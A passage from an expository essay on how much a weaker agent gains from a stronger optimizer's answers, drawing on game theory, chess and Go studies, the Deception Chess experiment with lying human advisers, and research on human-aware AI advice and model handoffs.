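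Watching many choices reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer what people want from what they do. Even when people act rationally, many sets of preferences can explain the same behavior, so researchers have to add assumptions. With suitable assumptions, the methods can be useful in practice. A Google Maps project described in the paper used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16–24%.

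The problem is harder if the person might be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of someone's behavior into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors of reasoning. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, any reward function fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner. Three of the possible explanations are:

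- The person wants nothing in particular and simply acts this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions that they do take, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these three are about as simple as any explanation that fits. A more sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Their argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

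Seeing how a rational person acts in enough different environments can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity about what they want, but not the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the observer in their model already knows everything the person would do. The observer also needs assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and these can't come from behavior alone. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. In ordinary chess, there is much less ambiguity because the rules supply the goal and a player's results are evidence of competence.

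### Using an answer in another state

Knowing the best action in one state may not help in the next. In the pawn ending, an agent that has learned only to push the pawn would miss the win if the pawn stood one square further back, and might do worse there than if it had never asked.

The value of an old answer depends on how likely the state is to have changed. In the road example, suppose the agent knows which road the optimizer took yesterday, and the traffic on the left-hand road is the same today with probability 0.5. Otherwise, that road is again equally likely to take 10, 30 or 60 minutes. Yesterday's answer then saves the agent 2.2 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 for today's answer. If the probability that the traffic is unchanged is 0.25 or less, yesterday's answer saves no time, because the agent would go left whichever road the optimizer took.

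A reason can apply to more states than a single action can. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether top players could learn ideas from AlphaZero and use them in new positions. They looked for these ideas as patterns in its neural network that distinguished the lines it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only ideas that seemed new to human play and that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For this test, they chose an earlier version that agreed with the full version in fewer than a fifth of the example positions before training. Training it on some examples of an idea improved its choices in other examples more than training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games did.

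Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. Next, they studied its calculations for those positions. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same ideas, though nobody had told them what the ideas were.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, in new positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
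| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, did equally well on 3 and worse on 2. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because there were only four players and the new positions may have been easier. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves, though players at that level already do so routinely.

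The grandmasters saw whole lines of play, which can reveal much more than a single move. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero instead played it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance weakens the black king enough for White to sacrifice a queen a few moves later, which would otherwise lose. Someone who learned only the first move would have little idea why it was good. The same grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four initial positions for this idea, but in two of the four later ones.

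Recognizing a move also doesn't help a player who doesn't trust it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that in the final test the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The researchers suggest that the players may have fallen back on more familiar strategies.

There is much more data on Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017.

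Memorizing the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would be less useful. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too, though this is weak evidence by itself because a player could have memorized KataGo's second choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had left all previously recorded sequences by move 21. So did moves that players made immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choice.

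Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game, and these moves improved. Before superhuman programs, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, and afterwards it scored 0.09 points lower.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't rule out other causes. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment that addresses this problem. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new AI, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. These gains reflect far more than the value of one answer, because players with an open-source program could study as many positions as they liked.

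People may fail to keep a good answer even when the state stays the same. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people looked for high-scoring routes through small networks. Players took turns in chains of eight, each seeing the previous player's route and score on the same network before choosing their own. In half the chains, an algorithm took the second turn. It performed about as well as a person, but it could choose routes with a large early loss and a later gain, which people tend to avoid.

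The person who came immediately after the algorithm scored higher than people in the all-human chains, but the advantage soon disappeared. People copied routes less faithfully when those routes required an early loss, which they were reluctant to accept. Participants did not know whether the previous player was a person or an algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain the result.

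## When the optimizer is a rival

When the optimizer is a rival, the agent wants to know its move in order to respond to it, whereas an agent that shares the optimizer's goal can copy the move.

In *matching pennies*, two players each put down a coin at the same time, showing heads or tails. The agent wins 1 from the rival if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If both players toss their coins, the agent's expected payoff is 0. If the agent can see the rival's coin first, it can match the coin and win 1 every time. The information is worth 1 however clever the rival is, because the agent can beat either choice once it sees it.

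The agent gains this much only if it learns the rival's actual choice. Learning that the rival decides by tossing a fair coin gains it nothing. If the rival shows heads 60% of the time, an agent that knows this can always show heads and get an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

### Why strong players randomize

The rival would lose every time if it chose its side by a rule the agent could work out, so it protects itself by tossing the coin. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows heads and *q* the probability that the agent does. The agent's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0 when p is 0.5, whatever q is. The agent can protect itself in the same way by setting q to 0.5. So 0 is both the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee itself and the lowest the rival can hold it to.

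John von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is such a number for every two-player game with finitely many options in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Games of this kind are called *zero-sum*. His result, which MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem* calls the fundamental theorem of game theory, says that

max over x of [ min over y of E(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of E(x, y) ] = v

Here x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose among their options, E is the first player's expected payoff, and v is the *value* of the game. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel had suspected that some games have no value, even when the players can randomize.

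On the left of the equation, the first player announces its probabilities and the second player responds. On the right, the second player announces first. Since the two sides are equal, a strong player loses nothing by publishing its probabilities, though it does lose by publishing its choice. In matching pennies, whoever shows a coin first pays 1.

Randomizing also protects a weak player from a strong one. An agent that tosses its coin has an expected payoff of 0 against any rival that can't see how the coin lands, so the rival gains nothing from its greater ability.

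*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) studies games in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's actual choice. In one game, the agent wins 1 if both players choose the first side, 2 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ, and the rival loses whatever the agent wins. Without information, the game has one *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, each player chooses the first side with probability 2/3, and the agent wins 0.67 on average.

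If the agent secretly sees the rival's choice, its expected payoff is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.33. But if the rival knows the agent has at least an even chance of seeing its choice, the rival always takes the first side, which limits its loss to 1. So if the information is free, the agent's expected payoff rises from 0.67 to 1 as the chance of seeing goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1.

Young and Belmonte also show that the information is worth nothing at an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, because the agent already knows what the rival will do. People may buy it anyway, and Young and Belmonte cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which people paid to learn their opponent's strategy even when it had no effect on their own choice.

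### When the moves are in the open

Chess players take turns, so the agent sees each of the rival's moves before replying. Hearing the next move a little early saves the agent only some thinking time. It can gain more by learning how the rival would answer a move the agent hasn't made yet.

Every chess position has a minimax value, the result when both sides play perfectly. A perfect rival never lets the agent do better than this value, even if the agent knows all the rival's replies in advance. A perfect agent already gets the minimax value without help, so knowing a perfect rival's replies is worth nothing to such an agent.

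A limited agent may be about to do worse. In one version of the pawn ending, White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e5, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's move. The agent, playing White, intends to push the pawn to e6. Black can then legally move only to f8, which loses because White's king goes to d7 and escorts the pawn to the last rank, or to d8, which draws. If White answers king to d8 by pushing the pawn to e7 with check, Black's king steps to e8, and White must either abandon the pawn or move its king to e6, which is stalemate. Waiting doesn't help White either.

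Suppose the agent had assumed that Black would play king to f8. If it learns that the rival would play king to d8, it can follow the line and see that its planned move leads to stalemate instead of a win. It moves its king to e6 instead and wins, for a realised gain of 0.5.

Knowing how the rival would reply to a move is equivalent to being able to take the move back after seeing the reply. It can show the agent that a move fails without showing which move would work. In the pawn ending, the agent has few alternatives to try. In a middlegame with 30 legal moves, it might have to ask about many of them, whereas an optimizer on its own side could name the right one immediately. The agent also has to understand the reply. If the reply is a quiet move whose purpose only becomes clear ten moves later, the agent may see nothing wrong and blunder anyway.

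Even a perfect player can gain from knowing how a fallible rival would reply. Suppose White plays perfectly in a drawn position, has ten moves that keep the draw, and Black would blunder into a loss after only one of them. If White picks among the ten at random, its expected score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If White knows Black's replies, it scores 1. The adversary that beat KataGo exploited this kind of knowledge by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

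### When the rival knows that the agent will look

In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive toward each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

Chicken has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 1/11. Swerving is then worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and going straight is worth the same (2 × 10/11 − 10 × 1/11), so neither driver can do better by changing.

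If the agent secretly learns what the rival will do, it goes straight when the rival is going to swerve, and swerves otherwise. This doubles its expected payoff from 0.91 to 1.82. But if the rival knows that the agent will see its choice before acting, the rival goes straight, because it knows that the agent will prefer 0 to −10. The agent then gets 0, which is less than it would expect if it couldn't see the rival's choice.

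To deter the rival, the agent would have to make itself unable to swerve. Announcing that it will ignore what it sees would not help, because the rival knows the agent would lose 10 by carrying out that threat once the rival is visibly going straight.

Better information can also hurt a firm. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 6, because it knows that the second's best reply will be only 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9, so the second firm loses 7 by being better informed.

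Information can also hurt both players. In another of Young and Belmonte's games, the agent gets 4 if the two players' choices match and 0 otherwise. The rival loses 1 if they match and gains 2 otherwise, or it can decline to play, which gives both players 0. Without information, both choose at random with equal odds, and the agent gets 2 on average and the rival 0.5. If the rival knows that the agent will see its choice and match it, the rival declines to play, and both get 0.

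The table gives the agent's expected payoff in each of these games, with the second firm as the agent in the last row.

| Game | No information | Agent sees the rival's choice in secret | Rival knows that the agent will see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, stakes of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies, stakes of 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Matching game that the rival can decline | 2 | 4 | 0 |
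| Two firms | 16 | 16 | 9 |

Secret information does no harm in any row. It is worth nothing to the second firm, which could already predict that the first firm would make 4 units.

A small chance of seeing the rival's choice can help the agent even when the rival knows about it. In the game that the rival can decline, the rival keeps playing as long as the agent's chance of seeing is below one third. Just below that threshold, the agent expects about 2.67 if the information is free. Above it, the rival declines and the agent gets 0. In Chicken, the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize survives until the agent's chance of seeing reaches 5/6, by which point the agent expects 1.67. Beyond that, the rival always goes straight. The agent then has to swerve even when it sees nothing, so being likely to see the rival's choice is enough to hurt it.

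In *Games with Espionage*, Solan and Yariv let players buy noisy reports of their opponents' decisions. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, describes the two opposing effects they found. The spy gains from knowing the opponent's plans, but an opponent that knows about the spying can commit to a plan and gain the advantage of moving first. Wang also cites a 2014 model by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, in which a company deciding whether to enter a market spies on the monopolist already there. If both know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits from it, and does so more as accuracy rises. If only the spy knows, greater accuracy helps the spy.

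### When more information can't hurt

Chicken and matching pennies differ in what the agent can guarantee. In a zero-sum game, the agent has a strategy that secures at least v against anything the rival does. It can still use that strategy after learning more, so information can't reduce its equilibrium payoff, even if the rival knows the agent has it. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* likewise finds that each player gains from knowing more. The same holds for chess, where the two players' scores always add up to 1, so learning a rival's true replies can't hurt a player who reasons correctly.

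In Chicken, the agent can guarantee itself at most 0, by swerving. It expected 0.91 only because the rival was usually cautious, and the rival had no reason to be cautious once it knew the agent would see its choice.

Information is also safe when the rival can't react to the fact that the agent has it. The rival's behavior is then a fixed part of the agent's situation, so the agent is in the same position as the single decision-maker in Good's theorem. Yang (2018), in *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information*, distinguishes this *covert* learning from *overt* learning, which everyone knows about.

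Neyman (1991) argues in *The positive value of information* that the usual examples of harmful information rest on an invalid comparison between equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows that the player is uninformed and one in which everyone knows that it is informed. Neyman instead places both cases inside one larger game and shows that a player can't be worse off at equilibrium when only its own information improves. In Chicken, for example, a rival that isn't sure whether the agent is informed must behave the same way in both cases, so an informed agent does at least as well as an uninformed one. The loss in the usual examples therefore comes from what the rival believes about the agent's information, and an agent that can't keep its information secret can still incur it.

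A third safe case is a game in which the players' interests coincide closely enough. *Positive value of information in games* proves that everyone benefits from more information if, once they have it, a single combination of payoffs is best for all of them. Players with shared goals, as in the earlier examples of copying, meet this condition, but the drivers in Chicken don't, because each does best when the other swerves. The paper also shows that for any set of possible payoffs without such a best combination, at least one player prefers less information in some game with those payoffs.

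Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change to the way information reaches a player would give that player less information and a higher expected utility. This doesn't imply that a rival will usually use the agent's knowledge against it, because they measure information by a single number, such as bits, and allow any kind of change. Even with no rival, an agent in the three-move example would lose 0.41 bits and gain 0.02 in utility by swapping the answer about move A for the answer about move C. In Bertschinger and colleagues' simulations of a firm that sees a competitor's output through a noisy channel, a little more information could help or hurt either firm, depending on how noisy the channel was to begin with.

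An outsider who decides what the players learn can have a lot of power over them. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) call such an outsider a "maven" and study which outcomes it can bring about by passing on information. For example, suppose Ann and then Ben guess aloud whether a card is red or black. If they guess the same color, each gets 2, whether or not they are right. If they differ, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets 0. The table shows each player's expected payoff when both know whom the maven has told the card's color.

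| Whom the maven tells | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Ann, or both of them | 2 | 2 |
| Ben only | 1 | 4 |

When nobody knows the color, Ben says the opposite of what Ann says, and each is right half the time. When Ann knows it, Ben can repeat her guess, and they get 2 each. The maven can make money without playing, because Ben would pay up to 1 for the maven to tell only him, and Ann would pay up to 2 to keep the maven silent.

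The agent's own discovery may also help a competitor. In *Expected Value of Shared Information for Competing Agents*, Tomasik (2013) describes a discovery worth $1,000 to the agent that would also lead a competitor to act in ways that cost the agent $3,000, so the agent would rather not make it. But if the discovery is worth $10,000 to the competitor, the competitor could pay the agent $6,000 for it, leaving each of them $4,000 better off. Tomasik thinks sharing is safer when the competitor is already working against the agent, because the agent then has less to lose if the competitor changes its mind.

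A player who knows the state can still gain from learning the other player's action. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe two investors whose project succeeds more fully if both invest. One knows exactly how good the project is, while the other gets only a rough signal. Suppose that, for a project of middling quality, investing pays 0.75 if both invest and −0.25 if only one does. The well-informed investor always invests, and the other invests half the time. The well-informed investor expects 0.25, while the other expects 0.375 because it never invests alone. If the well-informed investor could secretly learn the other's choice, its expected payoff would rise by 0.125 to match the other's.

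### Hiding what one knows

Because secrecy is valuable, an agent may have to leave some of its knowledge unused. After the Allies broke Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, they could not have acted on every message without revealing to the Germans that their code was no longer safe.

Wang models this as a repeated guessing game in which an informed player can guess right whenever it likes. The rival keeps estimating how often this player guesses right, and leaves for good when the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose the rival starts as if it had already seen one right guess and three wrong ones, and leaves when its estimate exceeds one half. A player that always guesses right wins three times before the rival leaves. A player that wins twice and then alternates between a deliberate miss and a win can continue forever. The second plan is better if a win in the next round is worth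 more than about 62% of a win now.

Wang acknowledges that such a regular pattern would itself look suspicious. But the rival in the model only counts right and wrong guesses and ignores their order.

Possible targets of spying have their own reasons to hide information. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a spy who either acts boldly and reveals the spying, or holds back and makes the target less suspicious. A less suspicious target is more likely to send truthful messages, which makes bold action more tempting to a spy who has been listening.

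### Asking instead of watching

A rival that knows the agent is asking can lie. In matching pennies, seeing the rival's coin is worth 1, but hearing the rival say "heads" is worth nothing. If the agent acted on the statement, the rival would say the opposite of what it planned to do.

Statements can still be useful when interests partly overlap. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of such advice in 1982. In its best-known version, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The adviser can say anything without penalty. The agent then picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the state. The adviser wants the agent's choice to exceed the state by a fixed bias *b*, and loses the square of the choice's distance from that target.

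Suppose b is 0.1. If the agent believed exact reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to each of them. If the agent then subtracted 0.1, the adviser would add more. Only a vague report can be credible, such as whether the state is below or above 0.3. The agent then picks 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of the reported range. When the state is exactly 0.3, the adviser wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it has no reason to lie when the state is on either side of 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, even a two-way report isn't credible, and the agent learns nothing.

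| What the agent can use, when b is 0.1 | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 |
| The adviser's statement | 0.031 |
| The adviser's decision, which the agent must accept | 0.010 |
| What the adviser chose for itself in the same state | 0 |

In the last row, the adviser has picked its own target without trying to influence anyone. The agent knows the adviser's bias, so it subtracts 0.1 from that target and finds the state exactly. Observing an optimizer's real choice can therefore be worth much more to the agent than being told what it would choose.

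The agent also does better by handing over the decision than by listening and then choosing for itself. An adviser that knows it will make the decision has no reason to be vague, and the agent loses only 0.01, the square of the bias b = 0.1. This advantage disappears when the bias is large. If b were 0.4, the agent would lose 0.16 by handing over the decision, almost twice what it would lose by choosing without help.

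### Deception Chess

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the agent knows what the adviser wants. An agent may instead have several advisers and not know which of them share its goals.

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe move worth 0.6 and a sacrifice that it gives a 0.3 chance of winning. An honest adviser would recommend the sacrifice only if it wins, and a liar only if it loses. If the agent is 70% sure that the adviser is honest, a recommended sacrifice has a 0.5 chance of winning, so the agent should play safe. It should follow the recommendation only if it is at least about 78% sure that the adviser is honest.

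A liar this consistent would be useful to anyone who knew it was lying, just as an expert who is always wrong would be. A more effective liar would give mostly good advice and lie only when it matters.

The forum writer Zane organized games to find out whether a weak chess player could use strong advisers when some of them were lying. *Deception Chess* (2023) describes a game in which the player, Alex, had one honest adviser and two who wanted Alex to lose. Alex's strength was equivalent to a US Chess Federation rating of roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers' to about 1500 to 1600. The advisers discussed the moves in a group chat. The opponent was a chess program, Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200 to 1300 on the same scale.

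Alex won the game but misjudged the advisers, giving aphyer, one of the liars, a 70% chance of being the honest one. Aphyer had spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, and expected to have time for sabotage later. But the program's play collapsed before aphyer could do much damage.

At one point, the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to d5. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, so aphyer invented a worry that the queen might be trapped there. Alex believed it and played something else. Engine analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Later in the game, the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning endgame. Everyone was suspicious, and Alex chose another move. An honest adviser can thus lose influence because its best advice looks like a trap.

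Alex judged the moves instead of testing the advisers, avoided positions that looked risky, and treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. Alex found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to think of a good one, and recognized good moves that Alex would not have thought of alone. Advice that the agent can check is useful no matter who gives it. If a rival told White to push the pawn in the original pawn ending, White could follow the line until the pawn became a queen and accept the advice without trusting the rival.

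The player, who was new to chess, lost the second game. The advisers, again one honest and two lying, were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 probably overstates its strength. With time running short, one liar suggested using a knight to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but the player made the capture immediately, lost the queen and was soon checkmated.

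This player was better than Alex at spotting the liars. The player was sure that one adviser was lying and, after learning at the end of the game that there had been two liars, identified the other with 90% confidence. But this didn't help the player find good moves. Because the player was so inexperienced, the advisers could explain little beyond the next move or two. They argued about general principles instead, and the honest one had trouble showing why its suggestions were better.

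One win and one loss are far too few results to estimate how often such players would succeed. The games also differed in the player's experience and the strength of the advisers, and the second player was confused about chess notation. Zane never got beyond these two games. Both liars in the first game were far weaker than a modern engine, and Alex doubted that the result would hold for a larger gap in skill.

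## One good move followed by the agent's own play

When a single choice settles the result, an agent that shares the optimizer's goals can't do better than copy the optimizer's choice. But the agent usually has more choices afterwards, and the optimizer may not be there to help. In chess, for example, a beginner who copies a move that would win for a grandmaster can still lose if they can't find the next one.

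The value of an action therefore depends on who makes the later choices. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies how to make sequences of decisions, write this value as Q:

Q(s, a) = the expected final utility of taking action a in state s and then continuing in a given way

Let Q_agent be the value when the agent makes all the later choices, and Q_opt the value when the optimizer makes them. If the agent copies one move and then plays on alone, its expected utility changes by

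Q_agent(s, optimizer's move) − Q_agent(s, agent's move)

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) likewise values an engine's move by how it changes the final result when weak players finish the game. A chess engine's own rating of a move is closer to Q_opt because it is based on strong play afterwards.

Suppose the optimizer would play a sharp move that wins if White finds two difficult follow-ups and loses otherwise. The optimizer always finds both, so the move is worth 1 to it. The agent finds each with probability 0.5, so the move is worth only 0.25 to the agent. On its own, the agent would play a quiet move worth 0.6. Copying the optimizer's move therefore lowers the agent's expected score by 0.35, although both want the same result and the optimizer has made no mistake.

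If the optimizer took over for the rest of the game, the agent's side would gain 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is −0.35 from the sharp move plus 0.75 from the optimizer's later play. An agent that copies only the sharp move and then plays on its own loses 0.35.

The table shows how the result depends on the agent's skill, if the quiet move stays at 0.6.

| Chance of finding each follow-up | Value of the sharp move | Gain from copying |
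|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +0.21 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | +0.40 |

An agent that knows its own limits can avoid the loss. When it is told the sharp move, it can still play the quiet move because it expects that it would probably make a mistake later in the sharp line. The answer is then worth nothing, but it does no harm. The formula for the value of information still holds, as long as U(a) is the action's value to this agent.

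Hearing the move may also improve the agent's later play. A player who learns that a grandmaster would give up a knight here has a reason to look for a win they would otherwise have missed. If this raises the chance of finding each follow-up from 0.5 to 0.8, copying becomes slightly better than the quiet move. So Q_agent should describe how the agent will play after hearing the answer, which may differ from how it usually plays.

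Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, multiplies probabilities in the same way to estimate how likely people are to follow an engine's main line. In his model, the chance of finding the best move depends on how much better it is than the second best. If the difference is half a pawn at each of four turns, his formula gives a beginner a 15% chance of finding all four moves, an intermediate player 29% and an expert 97%. He applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for players who aren't experts.

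The conclusion is plausible, but the model is rough. Barthelemy set the skill levels from approximate estimates. Also, a player who plays a move half a pawn worse than the best one may still win, so the chance of reproducing a whole line can be much lower than the chance of getting a good result from it.

### Choosing a move for someone else

The best move to tell the agent is the one with the highest Q_agent, which can differ from the optimizer's own best move, the one with the highest Q_opt. Similarly, a doctor may give a patient different answers to "What would you do?" and "What should I do, given that I'll have to manage the treatment alone?"

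Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, show that an assistant that may replace only one of a person's moves should choose the move with the highest value under that person's own later play. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the person makes all the remaining moves. Estimating those values is harder, because the assistant needs to know how the person is likely to go wrong, and being better at chess doesn't give it that knowledge.

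Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from online games to predict a player's next move and the result of the game, given the player's rating. In 500,000 positions from games by players at five rating levels, they compared Stockfish's move with the move that the network predicted would work best for the player. They scored each move by simulating 64 continuations with human-like play on both sides. The network's move did over 2% better than Stockfish's for players rated 800, but only about 0.3% better for players rated 2400.

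The simulations favour the network's choices somewhat, because the same network chose the moves and played out the games. They also don't show how much of the advantage comes from the agent's own weaknesses. The simulated opponent was no stronger than the player, so a move could do well because it was easy to follow up or because the opponent was likely to answer it badly. Someone facing a stronger opponent might need different advice.

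The researchers also tested 20 people over 600 games. Each game began just after either a human-like move, Stockfish's move or the network's recommendation, and the person then played on alone against the network. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the network's recommendations than after either alternative. At the lowest ratings, the advantage over Stockfish's moves was more than 35%. The strongest players did equally well after the network's recommendations and Stockfish's moves, although the simulations had predicted a gap of at least 20% at every level.

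Narayanan and colleagues picked positions where they expected a large gap, since finding a typical difference could have taken tens of thousands of games. These large differences therefore don't mean that Stockfish usually gives beginners bad advice. The study shows that such positions exist and that a model of human play can find them. The 500,000 random positions give a better idea of how much they matter overall.

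An assistant can also leave part of the choice to the agent. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that narrows the available actions and lets the person choose among those that remain. In the example, the optimizer could rule out every move except the sharp one and the quiet one. The agent could then choose between them using what it knows about its own ability, which the optimizer might not know.

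### If the agent can ask again

Suppose the agent can ask one more question after playing the sharp move. The optimizer supplies one follow-up and the agent must find the other, so the sharp move is worth 0.5, still less than the quiet move. With two more questions, the agent wins for certain. If extra answers don't help after the quiet move, the first extra question is worth nothing and the second is worth 0.4. The safe with the ten-digit code had the same pattern, since nine digits were worthless without the tenth.

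The agent may not be sure of getting help. If it gets an answer with probability *h* at each follow-up and otherwise has an even chance of finding the move itself, the sharp move is worth ((1 + h)/2)². This is more than 0.6 only if *h* is above about 0.55. Longer lines need more reliable help. With 21 difficult follow-ups, an agent that gets help 95% of the time would win only about 59% of its games.

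The same problem arises when the optimizer is always available but the agent doesn't always follow its advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who follows a recommendation with some fixed probability and otherwise does what they usually do. Even if the person rarely departs from the advice, a plan that is optimal when always followed can be arbitrarily worse than their usual behavior. The best recommendations therefore depend on how often the person will follow them. The paper cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by nearly 6%.

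As the optimizer makes more of the choices, its own best moves become better advice. In simulated full games, Narayanan and colleagues let an assistant replace a varying share of a player's moves. For players rated 800, moves chosen to suit human play did better than Stockfish's even when the assistant could replace half of the player's moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only when the assistant could replace up to about 5%. When the assistant intervened more often, Stockfish's moves did better because the player was no longer continuing alone.

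### If the agent learns the plan

The optimizer could instead explain the follow-ups in advance. If they are the same whatever Black does, a three-move plan is enough and the sharp move is worth 1. But if Black has two reasonable replies at each turn, and each needs a different follow-up, the full plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 moves. Asking the optimizer at each turn would take only three answers. With ten follow-ups, the full plan would contain 2,047 moves, compared with 11 answers.

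A single line of play is shorter, but it stops applying if the opponent departs from it. Suppose the optimizer gives the agent one line, and Black departs from it half the time at each turn, after which the agent has to find any remaining follow-ups itself. With the line, the sharp move is worth 0.5 to the agent, twice as much as without it but still less than the quiet move.

Knowing the purpose of a move may help in more situations than knowing a list of moves. Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 105 people who played a game about running a restaurant kitchen. Some received only an instruction, such as "chop the tomato", while others also learned which meal it was for. When the advice was sound, those who knew the meal had the fewest delays. They also had fewer delays in a final game without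 advice.

In some groups, about 15% of the recommendations were deliberately bad, and people who knew the intended meal avoided more of them. People who were instead given a list of every meal an action might serve did worse than those told only the intended meal. Each group had only 15 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Software engineering offers a larger test, because one AI model can start a task and another can finish it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) used 500 real programming problems and a stronger and a weaker model from each of two families, Claude and GPT. The weaker model received the files the stronger one had edited, in some runs with the stronger model's full working record and in others without it. The table shows the average share of problems solved, counting only those the stronger model had not finished before the handover.

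| Who did the work | Claude models | GPT models |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Stronger model, then weaker model with the files only | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Stronger model, then weaker model with the files and record | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Stronger model alone | 75.8% | 85.8% |

With the record, the weaker model kept 50% of the stronger one's advantage in the Claude pair and 79% in the GPT pair. With only the files, it kept 28% and 53%. The record seems to have helped because it came from a stronger model, since a stronger model taking over from a weaker one did better without the weaker one's record.

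These figures come from much more help than a single action. The researchers timed the handovers by how long the stronger model usually took, and by the latest handover, half of its runs on similar problems would already have finished. In many cases, the stronger model had probably done much of the work before the handover.

### Training the optimizer to work with a weaker partner

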